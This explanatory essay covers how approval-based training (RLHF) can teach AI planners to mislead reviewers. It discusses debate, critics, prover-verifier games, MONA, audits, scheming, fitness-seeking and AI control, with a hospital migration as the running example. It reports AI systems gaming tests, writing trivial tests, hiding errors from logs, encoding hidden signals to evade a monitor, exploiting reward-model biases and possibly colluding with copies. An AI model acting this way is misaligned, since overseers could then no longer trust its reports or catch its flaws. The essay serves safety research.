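Participants were almost equally satisfied at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the better chatbot. However, participants tested only the finished models. All the training ratings came from simulated users, who may be easier or harder to mislead than real ones.

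The outcome was also very easy to simulate, because it depended on a feature listed in a table. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, since its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. This is right about the wording of advice, but a planner also chooses what to propose, and it could learn to propose plans that succeed only in the simulation. If every simulated restore took four hours, the simulation would show the hospital's clinics opening on time, and the plan with the untested restore would earn a good rating.

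Some flaws also stay hidden in accurate simulations, as they do in real outcomes. Suppose one migration in fifty fails its checks and needs the restore. In the other forty-nine, the clinics open on Monday and the rater sees a success. Hindsight would reliably expose the flaw only if someone made the simulated checks fail on purpose.

### When does more information remove the incentive to look good?

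Giving raters more information works if it shows them the thing they would otherwise have to guess. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, a rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the average value of those possibilities. Let $G$ be the true value of an outcome and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that raters infer from what they see. The difference between them is

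$$G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $E^{+}$ is the amount by which raters overestimate the outcome and $E^{-}$ the amount by which they underestimate it. Only one of them can be above zero for any given outcome.

Ordinary RLHF maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, so it favors the policy that looks best to raters. If a different policy is actually better, the favored policy has a higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower average $G$ than that one, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the harmful forms of these two changes *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*, neither of which requires intent. An assistant inflates its performance when it hides an installation's error messages from the log that raters read. It overjustifies when it fills the log with details that the user doesn't want, which keeps raters from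 suspecting that it skipped a step.

The hospital's restore shows why better information can help a manager more than trust or suspicion. Suppose a migration is worth 10 points with a tested restore and 0 with an untested one, and a rehearsal subtracts 3 points because it delays the move. The manager reads a plan that doesn't mention a test, but believes with probability $b$ that the hospital tested this restore earlier, so she values the plan at $10b$. She values a plan with a rehearsal at 7.

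Training favours the plan without a rehearsal at every hospital if $b$ is above 0.7, and the plan with one at every hospital if $b$ is below 0.7. No level of trust therefore gives the right result both for hospitals that have tested the restore and for those that haven't. Giving the manager access to the hospital's test records solves this, because the manager can then value each plan correctly.

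With full information, raters who behave as the theory assumes reveal the true value of every outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. But the theory assumes that raters understand what they see, and Wang's AI judge accepted many wrong answers despite having all the information it needed. The theory also assumes that the evidence comes from the environment, not from the AI's own account of it. If a planner writes the test records itself, showing them to the manager may only give the planner another document to make convincing.

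Where raters can't get full information, developers could instead correct for what raters don't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four tiny simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy. When they gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the simulated rater could see and believe, it found the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to distinguish a successful installation with error messages switched off from one with them left on. This is a proof of concept, because real raters' beliefs would be much harder to specify.

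### Critics and debate

A critic can help without adding new facts, by directing a reviewer's attention. For example, a model can flag that the hospital's plan cites no test, even without information that the restore takes thirty hours.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an early demonstration from OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticize computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The 63% figure measures approval, and the researchers had trained the critics with RLHF, so a critic could also learn to sound more perceptive than it is. The critics invented some bugs, but people working with a critic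 invented fewer than the critic alone and found about as many real ones.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed results of early tests. Debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, because they could quote the relevant parts. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

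*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges with the same information. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its answer without a critic. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones.

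| Debaters | Judge | Tasks | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the false-acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the Qwen pairing was half as large but still significant. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and more rounds of argument had no measurable further effect.

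The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked answers much less often after the critic responded, and treated its disagreement as one more opinion to report. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

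The critic may help partly by undoing the effect of one-sided advocacy. Elasky and colleagues found that hearing only the proposer's defence made judges more likely to agree with the proposer, whether it was right or wrong. Withholding a planner's pitch from the reviewer might therefore be an easy improvement even without a critic.

Debate can also help people judge more accurately. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Combining several people's post-debate judgments by weighted voting brought accuracy to 65.3%.

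The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 the data don't support that claim. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

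The debaters in both 2026 experiments argued to persuade, but their answers did not come from training on the judge's approval. An approval-trained planner would have thousands of chances to learn which flaws the reviewer and critic miss together. A critic that does well against ordinary wrong answers could therefore do worse against that planner.

Other researchers have optimized the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, although the judges couldn't see the source text. They also describe two 2026 studies that used debate in training. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues improved a model's mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

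### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can train the model to write answers in which errors are easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that rewarding only correct final answers can have the opposite effect. A model trained this way on school mathematics problems became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem several ways in the same answer, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. A planner trained purely on results could similarly become harder to review as it improves.

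Their remedy is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.

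Training on the sneaky solutions teaches the verifier to catch errors it had missed, so it is harder to fool in the next round. The helpful prover then has to convince the verifier in ways that a wrong solution can't easily copy. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct.

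But the helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax* and suggest that having one model solve the problem and another write a checkable explanation might reduce it. For a planner, this would be risky if the explanation left out a weakness in the plan that had come up in the first model's reasoning.

The sneaky prover is the closest match in these tests to a planner optimized to convince. Its errors became subtler during training, and people judged its solutions less accurately, although the researchers warn that the human test had design flaws. The verifier became more resistant to new provers trained to attack it. In this experiment, the same model acted as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. The training therefore produced a better reviewer but also a model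 that can write convincing errors on request.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, as ordinary RLHF does. They trained each prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then retrained the verifier on the prover's output. Provers generally took longer to exploit later verifiers, but people found the solutions no easier to judge. A similar caveat about the quality of the human test applies. Repeatedly retraining a reward model may delay overoptimization without making answers easier for people to check.

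The verifier worked well when its training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. A smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

The method also depends on problems with known answers. A developer could use past migrations with known results, but there are far fewer of those than school mathematics problems, and a verifier trained on them might not recognize a new kind of flaw.

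### Should training reward foresight or results?

Some researchers propose approval training itself as a safeguard against a different failure. When a model acts over many steps, a reward for results can teach it to prepare an exploit early and profit from it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevent this by rewarding each step separately. The two objectives for step $i$ are

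$$\text{ordinary: } \max\; r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r_j\Big] \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } \max\; r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at that step and $r_i^{I}$ is its immediate part. $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what happens. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but training encourages only the kinds of foresight that the overseer finds sensible.

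In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward favoured valid tests and programs that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer is the same, and then a poor program that passed them all. MONA used the same rewards, but the test-writing step earned nothing from the program's later success. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had originally prompted the model to write bad programs so that training had something to improve.

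In a second experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from its own summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Training with MONA stopped the model from signalling nationality in this way.

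Farquhar and colleagues present the model's hidden code as a way to evade a monitor that penalized mentions of nationality. But in one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding such mentions, and the model still used the code. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding results can lead a model to collude with itself across steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor taught it to conceal anything.

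The same problem could arise if a hospital's planner also ran the migration. A planner rewarded for opening the clinics on time might learn to choose a small, easy sample of records for Sunday's check. Under MONA, that choice would earn reward only if the overseer thought the sample made for a good check.

However, MONA changes nothing when a reviewer reads and approves a whole plan at once, because the plan is then a single step and its reward is the reviewer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent single-step problems such as sycophancy, and that a model still has an incentive to make the rater expect good results. They argue that such problems are usually easier to detect than exploits spread over many steps. This is plausible for a program that simply lists the expected test answers, but less so for an untested restore in a long plan.

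Rewarding a planner for results has advantages that rewarding it for approval lacks. If a migration visibly fails, the planner can't earn a reward by explaining it well. Results also expose mistakes that all the reviewers share, as they did when researchers carried out the AI-generated research ideas. And a good plan can be rewarded even if nobody would have approved it. The MONA paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant, and which MONA would probably not have learned.

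However, results arrive late, are expensive to collect for plans, and rarely reveal a flaw that matters only in an emergency. They are also only as reliable as the measurement, which the model may be able to influence.

This last point is also central to the disagreement with hindsight feedback. Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of approval in which a fixed copy of a model read the summary and completed the loan task, and the result determined the summary's reward. The hidden code returned because the summary's tone influenced the copy's decision. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good, not on its results. But the measured result in that experiment rewarded using nationality, which the designers didn't want. In the shopping experiment, the simulated result was what the user wanted, and hindsight made the advice more honest. Hindsight is safer when developers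 trust the measure of success. If a model could tamper with that measure over several steps, foresight is safer.

Better forecasts can narrow the difference. The overseer could commission a research project or open a prediction market, in which people bet on how well a step will turn out. But a market can fail in the same way as a simulation. If traders notice the hidden nationality code, they will predict a high reward and bid up the step's price.

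The researchers advised against using MONA in the AI systems of January 2025 because the risks were limited and MONA reduces performance. They recommended more monitoring first. The case for that advice has weakened since the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Audits that stay out of training

None of these remedies tells a hospital how many of its approved plans are flawed. For that, someone has to check a random sample more thoroughly than reviewers do, for instance by rehearsing the restore. Suppose reviewers approve 655 of 1,000 plans, as in the earlier example of routine tasks, and auditors examine 100 of the approved ones. If they find $k$ flawed plans among $n$, the estimate and its standard error are

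$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If auditors find 18 flawed plans in a sample of 100, the estimated share of flawed plans is 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 27%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many audits. If the auditors found no flawed plans in the 100, the true share could still be as high as 3%.

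This is the flawed share of approved plans. To estimate the false-acceptance rate, auditors also have to sample rejected plans:

| | Plans | Flawed in a sample of 100 | Estimated flawed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 655 | 18 | 118 |
| Rejected | 345 | 83 | 286 |

Reviewers therefore approved about 118 of 404 flawed plans, or 29%.

The audited plans have to be chosen at random, since auditing only suspicious plans would miss flawed ones that look convincing. The planner also mustn't be able to tell which plans will be audited, or it could learn to write those differently. Auditors miss flaws too, so the estimated rate of false acceptance is usually too low.

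Auditors' verdicts are the best judgments available, but using them as a reward can leave a planner with only the flaws that auditors miss. If 1,000 approved plans include 850 that are sound, 100 with flaws that an audit finds and 50 with flaws that it misses, a full audit would measure a flaw rate of 10%, when the true rate is 15%. If developers then train the planner to produce only the kinds of plan that pass the audit, in the same proportions, the true rate will fall to 5.6% and the measured rate to 0%. The measured rate will stay at 0% even if harder tasks later raise the share of plans with missed flaws to 20%. And if those flaws make a plan slightly more likely to pass than a sound one, further training will make them more common without the audit detecting the increase.

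Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. In their hypothetical example, a scanner catches an agent sending out malicious code. An agent trained against the scanner might learn to compress the code rather than stop sending it.

A developer who keeps audit verdicts out of the reward can still use them to halt a release or choose between versions of a planner. This also creates some optimization pressure, but choosing among five versions creates far less than thousands of training updates do.

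The hospital could also respond to an audit by requiring a test log for every restore. Reviewers would then reject plans without one, and the next round of approval training would teach the planner to include one. The rule would be worth having, but later auditors would need to check that the log is genuine and look for flaws that the rule doesn't cover.

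## Is a planner that misleads without intent easier to guard against than one that schemes?

A planner that misleads without intent is usually easier to guard against than one that schemes. It has no goal of its own to protect, so a direct question or an unfamiliar check often exposes flaws that a schemer would work to hide. But it is harder to guard against than a planner that makes ordinary mistakes, because its flaws are concentrated in places reviewers don't check. Researchers disagree about how long it will remain easier to guard against than a schemer, and about which of the two is more dangerous.

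### Between honest error and scheming

An honest error doesn't depend on whether a reviewer will catch it. An engineer who forgets to rehearse restoring a backup would forget whether or not the hospital's IT manager was likely to notice, so only some errors of this kind fall in the parts of the plan she checks. In strategic deception, the planner hides a flaw because it expects the reviewer to object. A *schemer* does this to pursue a long-term goal of its own, and behaves well while observed so that it can act on that goal later.

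An approval-trained planner falls between these extremes. Training removed the errors that reviewers caught, so the remaining errors are more likely to be ones they miss, even though the planner need not intend to deceive anyone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple case of training that produced the right behaviour for the wrong reason. A program earned reward in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin, and its developers would have seen nothing wrong as long as the coin stayed there.

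Some planners in this middle ground have only habits, such as writing confident rollback steps. Others represent what their grader rewards and adjust their work to fit, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. They test for this by giving a model contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

| | Honest error | Approval-trained planner | Schemer |
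|---|---|---|---|
| Where the flaws are | Anywhere | Mostly where reviewers don't look | Where they serve its goal and seem safe from discovery |
| A new check | Catches its usual share | Usually works until the planner trains against it | May fail the first time, if the planner anticipates it |
| A direct question | Gets a true answer if the planner has the information | Often gets a true answer | Gets a true answer if lying looks too risky |
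| A copy of the planner as reviewer | Shares its ignorance | Shares its blind spots | May help it to hide the flaw |

### What an approval is worth as evidence

An approval is evidence that a plan is sound only to the extent that reviewers approve sound plans more often than flawed ones. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It divides $s$, the share of sound plans that reviewers approve, by the false-acceptance rate $\alpha$:

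$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} \times \frac{s}{\alpha}$$

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the false-acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after RLHF. If we assume reviewers approve 90% of sound work, the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 3.0 to 1.9. If we also assume half of all items are sound before review, the chance that an approved item is sound falls from 75% to 65%.

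| Share of items that are sound before review | Chance that an approved item is sound, at 29.6% false acceptance | The same, at 47.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 32% |
| 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 80% | 92% | 88% |

The loss is small when the planner is usually right and larger on hard tasks, where people have more need of the review.

These inputs are contested because the experiment had few evaluators and truncated some problem descriptions. Nobody has measured these rates for hospital migrations or construction schedules, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't estimate how much to trust a real plan.

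Training can also raise the share of sound work, which helps offset a higher false-acceptance rate. If 62% of the planner's items were sound instead of 50%, an approved item would again be sound 75% of the time, even at the higher rate. In the reading experiments, correctness hardly changed, so training provided no such offset.

### When a second reviewer adds nothing

A worried manager might ask a colleague for a second opinion and go ahead only if both approve. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same flaws. If their verdicts on flawed items have a correlation of $\rho$, then

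$$P(\text{both approve a flawed item}) = \alpha^2 + \rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

The false-acceptance rate falls from 47.9% to 23% if the reviewers are independent ($\rho = 0$) and stays at 47.9% if they have exactly the same blind spots ($\rho = 1$). The table uses the same correlation for sound items, again on the assumption that half of all items are sound.

| Second reviewer | Flawed items approved by both | Sound items approved by both | Chance that an item approved by both is sound |
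|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 90% | 65% |
| Independent | 23% | 81% | 78% |
| Overlapping blind spots ($\rho = 0.5$) | 35% | 86% | 71% |
| Same blind spots ($\rho = 1$) | 48% | 90% | 65% |

Adding reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose 40% of flawed plans contain a flaw that every such reviewer misses, and each reviewer independently approves 13% of the rest. One reviewer then approves 48% of flawed plans, and requiring ten reviewers to agree only lowers that to 40%. If each reviewer still approved 48% but their errors were fully independent, all ten would approve fewer than one flawed plan in a thousand.

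Approval training makes this worse even if the reviewers don't change. In the earlier example of 1,000 routine plans, reviewers approve 10% of plans with visible flaws and 85% of plans with hidden ones. Before training, one reviewer approves 29% of the flawed plans, while two who judge independently within each type of flaw both approve 19%. The second reviewer therefore stops about a third of the flawed plans that the first lets through. After one round of training, the figures are 65% and 54%, so the second reviewer stops less than a fifth, because most of the remaining flaws are ones both reviewers tend to miss.

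Most of the evidence that AI reviewers have overlapping blind spots comes from practical use. Greenblatt reports in his essay for Redwood Research that write-ups occasionally convinced a separate copy of the model that work was genuine, even when the copy was told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. He doesn't say how often two reviewers failed on the same work, which a developer would need to know.

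Giving a second reviewer different evidence is more likely to make the review independent than choosing a different person. Another IT manager who reads the same migration plan will probably approve the same untested restore, but a database administrator who runs the restore on a spare server and times it will not depend on the planner's wording.

### Safeguards that fail against selected flaws

Spot checks work well against errors scattered at random. If four of a plan's 40 factual claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one error. But suppose she has the means to check only 30 of the claims, and training has left all four errors among the other ten. Every claim she checks will then be correct, which will make her more confident in the plan. A random sample helps only if she thoroughly checks every claim in it, including those that take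 a day to verify.

Fluency also stops being a useful cue, for a similar reason. A muddled argument is often a sign of muddled thinking, as it was before RLHF in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. If training makes flawed plans as fluent as sound ones, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information about whether a plan is sound. The ratio can fall below 1 if sound plans are less fluent because they describe their risks. A manager who trusted the more fluent plan would then do worse than one who ignored fluency.

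### What remains easier than with a schemer

Direct questions often get true answers, as they did from Greenblatt's agents, and sometimes he only had to ask whether they noticed any issues. So the hospital's manager can ask the planner what it has no evidence for, even if she doesn't know that the restore is the weak point. The planner may well mention the restore, whereas a schemer would have a reason to mention something else.

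This advantage depends on how developers train the planner to answer questions. If developers reward reassuring answers, they will be selecting answers for human approval, just as they did with the plans. The planner also can't report a flaw it doesn't represent internally, and models trained to persuade became worse at recognizing their own fabrications.

New checks also tend to work at first against a planner that misleads without intent, because training can only favour plans that pass the checks in use at the time. If the hospital starts asking for a timed restore, the planner has had no chance to learn a way round it. A scheming planner, however, could recognize the threat and prepare a false log for the first inspection.

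However, a planner that represents its graders may not need retraining to adapt to a new check. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have 52 biases and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others that it had never practised on, because it had learned that reward models have them. The researchers produced this behaviour on purpose, so the experiment shows that it is possible but is little evidence of how often ordinary approval training produces it. It does suggest that a reward-seeking planner could adapt to a new check merely from a description of it.

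A copy of the planner is also safer as a reviewer if neither copy schemes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), an essay by Alex Mallen, discusses *fitness-seekers*, AI systems motivated mainly by doing well in training and evaluation. A copy that cares only about its own reward gains nothing by covering for the copy it is checking and would report that copy if rewarded for doing so, whereas two schemers with the same long-term goal would have a reason to cooperate. But a copy with no reason to collude can still miss the flaw, and Mallen expects it to let through misbehaviour that careful inspection wouldn't flag.

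### Would an honest planner be enough?

Even if developers could guarantee that a planner never tried to deceive anyone, training it on approval could still lead people to accept bad plans. The hospital's plan might include three true statements: Friday's backup finished without errors, the supplier supports restores from such backups, and staff have twelve hours before the clinics open. The manager would probably conclude that staff can restore the system in time, although the plan doesn't include that claim.

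Almost any statement makes some of a reader's beliefs more accurate and others less, so a rule against misleading anyone isn't enough. A planner has to determine which false impressions matter to the reader, which requires a good model of what the reader values. Developers who set out only to prevent deception would therefore have to solve much of the larger problem of getting AI systems to act on human values.

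Plans that postpone decisions are harder still. If the manager approves a step that lets the planner revise the schedule as results come in, she approves how decisions will be made without seeing the decisions themselves. Each revision might look reasonable given the one before, yet the final schedule might be one she would have rejected at the start.

Few people propose to solve deception and then rely on approval for everything else, so in its purest form this argument applies to a position hardly anyone holds. It is also stronger for some plans than for others. Whether a restore finishes in twelve hours is a question of fact, and a planner that volunteered every fact the manager would want would have told her that nobody has tested the restore time. That standard is much higher than not lying, but it would fix this plan. It would help less with a plan to merge two hospitals, where the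 manager may not yet know what she would regret.

### Planners that aim at approval

Some alignment researchers object to building AI systems whose own aim is to find plans that an evaluator will rate highly. This objection does not rule out using ratings in training.

One planner might search for plans that get the clinics open safely on Monday, while another searches for plans the manager will rate highly. While both are weak, they write similar plans. As the second gets better at predicting her ratings, it finds phrases and omissions that raise them whether or not the clinics open. The first planner can also make mistakes that the manager misses, but it isn't searching for them. If the hospital uses the second, it pays for a planner that looks for errors in the manager's judgment and also for safeguards to protect her from it. A better evaluator doesn't remove this conflict, because a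 wide enough search will find whatever errors are left.

Critics reply that the first planner has to be trained, and if raters reward a plan because they wrongly believe that its restore works, training may instil the aim of including a restore step instead of the aim of restoring the system. A capable planner would pursue that mistaken aim just as hard. The critics also point out that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this planner can't exploit it, not perfect, and that the evaluator could examine the planner's reasoning as well as the finished plan. Considering only two or three plans isn't safe either if the process that generated them had already selected for approval.

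Defenders of the objection answer that a slightly wrong aim does less damage than an active search for errors. That depends on how the aim is wrong. A planner that cares a little too much about opening on time would still open the clinics, while one that cares only about whether the plan includes a restore step could leave the hospital without its records. The critics seem right that faulty ratings remain a problem even without the approval-seeking design. But the objection still identifies a difference that matters after training, because a planner that searches for errors would treat each new safeguard as something to get past.

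Ordinary training may push models towards scheming. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. *Demand characteristics* offers an explanation that involves no misaligned goal. Models learn about RLHF and evaluations from their pretraining text, so they can work out what a task is testing, much as a volunteer in a psychology experiment might guess what the researchers hope to see. If that reasoning earns higher rewards, reinforcement learning strengthens it.

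The behaviour is widespread, whatever the motivation. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models tasks they could score highly on by doing something unintended. Every model tested did this at non-negligible rates in most of the eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Grok 4 had the highest rates and the Claude models the lowest. The researchers identify reinforcement learning for reasoning as one of the causes.

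### Is plausible but poor work the greater danger?

AI control research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they scheme. Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that plausible but low-quality work from AI systems is more likely than scheming to lead to catastrophe. In Wentworth's scenario, a company builds an AI system of roughly human ability and asks it how to make a far more capable one safe. The answer looks good but is wrong. The company can't test it without building the more capable, dangerous system, so it builds the system.

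Wentworth thinks that many researchers' estimate of a 2 to 20% chance of successful scheming by such an early system is sensible, but that most of the risk lies elsewhere. When a commenter suggested that companies could first test the system on problems with checkable answers, he replied that success there might not carry over to problems whose answers are hard to verify. On those problems, evaluators have predictable biases, and training selects for work that appeals to those biases. The selection formula gives the same result for planners.

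Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, accepted that Wentworth had described its main limitations. But he was not convinced that these limitations mean control should get less than about 20% of safety research, because stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seems valuable under many assumptions. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that their central disagreement was whether early scheming is likely and hard to fix. He added that neither of them had fully argued the point.

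Another commenter estimated the benefits of both kinds of research and concluded that both deserve billions of dollars. The commenter assumes a 10% risk from early systems and a 99% risk from superintelligence, and supposes that each billion dollars spent on one of these risks multiplies the odds of surviving it by about 2.7. The chance of surviving both starts at 0.9%. Spending a billion dollars on the early risk raises it to 0.96%, while spending a billion on the later one raises it to 2.4%. Both may be worth funding given the stakes, but on these assumptions the first billion does far more good if it is spent on the risk from superintelligence, as Wentworth prefers.

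Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, finds Wentworth's claim plausible and infers that safety researchers and developers of more capable AI share an interest in reducing poor work by AI. A commenter objected that AI that produces poor work may just be less capable, in which case progress would fix the problem. The file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues only partly support the objection, because stronger models left fewer gaps but weren't significantly more honest about the gaps they did leave.

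Greenblatt's forecast moved closer to Wentworth's. At the start of 2025 he expected blatant cheating that people could easily spot afterwards. By April 2026 he thought it more likely that highly capable systems would do sloppy work that looked good, at least around the time AI fully automates AI research. He is more optimistic than Wentworth that companies' employees will notice such work. He would worry much more about scheming if models began to reason, or to store shared memories, in a form that people can't read.

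Current evidence favours Wentworth's view that misleading without intent is the more common problem, since overstated reports turn up in ordinary use and there is no comparable evidence of long-term scheming. But this doesn't settle which problem would do more harm. If a thousand hospitals had untested backup restores, they would suffer scattered failures, most of them recoverable, whereas a schemer could time a failure to do the most damage. In Wentworth's own scenario, though, a single bad plan is enough to cause disaster.

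### Can success-seeking turn into scheming?

Mallen gives three reasons why fitness-seekers are safer than schemers. Fitness-seekers often want things that are easy to provide, different copies usually have no shared goal, and their misbehaviour tends to be noticeable at first. But he also describes several ways this advantage could disappear.

Developers' own response to cheating may push a planner toward scheming. Training against the cheating they notice may make the planner honest, or it may leave only the cheating they miss, as with audit verdicts used as a reward. Repeating this training pushes the planner to be patient and to care how it looks over a longer period. Greenblatt describes a similar pressure in how companies choose training methods. They keep the methods whose models score well in training and behave well in use, and a schemer would do both.

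The change could also happen after training. A planner that hides one problem may then have to hide the fact that it did so. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal while working on a very large task and pass it to other copies through shared notes or files. Someone outside the company could offer a fitness-seeker the high scores it wants in return for help. And a sufficiently capable system might conclude that taking control from people is the most reliable way to secure its reward, even if the reward is modest.

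Much of this is speculation, as Mallen acknowledges, but an experiment supports part of it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models. Other forms of misalignment increased only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. Because the researchers told the model how to cheat, the result doesn't show how often this happens unprompted. It also concerns cheating that a model can recognize as cheating. A planner that has only picked up a habit of writing confident rollback steps may have nothing comparable to generalize from.

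Mallen considers *inoculation prompting* a promising precaution. Developers tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the task, so that exploiting them doesn't conflict with following instructions. He would combine this with a smaller amount of carefully supervised training without that permission.

Observers may find it difficult to tell when a planner that misleads without intent has begun to scheme. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* treats as a separate case a model that pleases its overseers in order to accomplish something else later, which may be harder to correct through training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the more speculative possibility that a system that cares about rewards far in the future would act like a schemer because it expects later AI systems to take over and reward it for helping. In both cases, the behaviour reviewers see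 and approve could be the same as a harmless planner's.

Visible misbehaviour is therefore partly good news. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR found it reassuring that the model's cheating was so obvious, because more serious problems would probably come to light too. METR also warned about future models that show far fewer such tendencies. If the hospital's next planner never seemed to overstate a test, it might have become honest or learned which overstatements nobody checks, and its approved plans could look the same either way.
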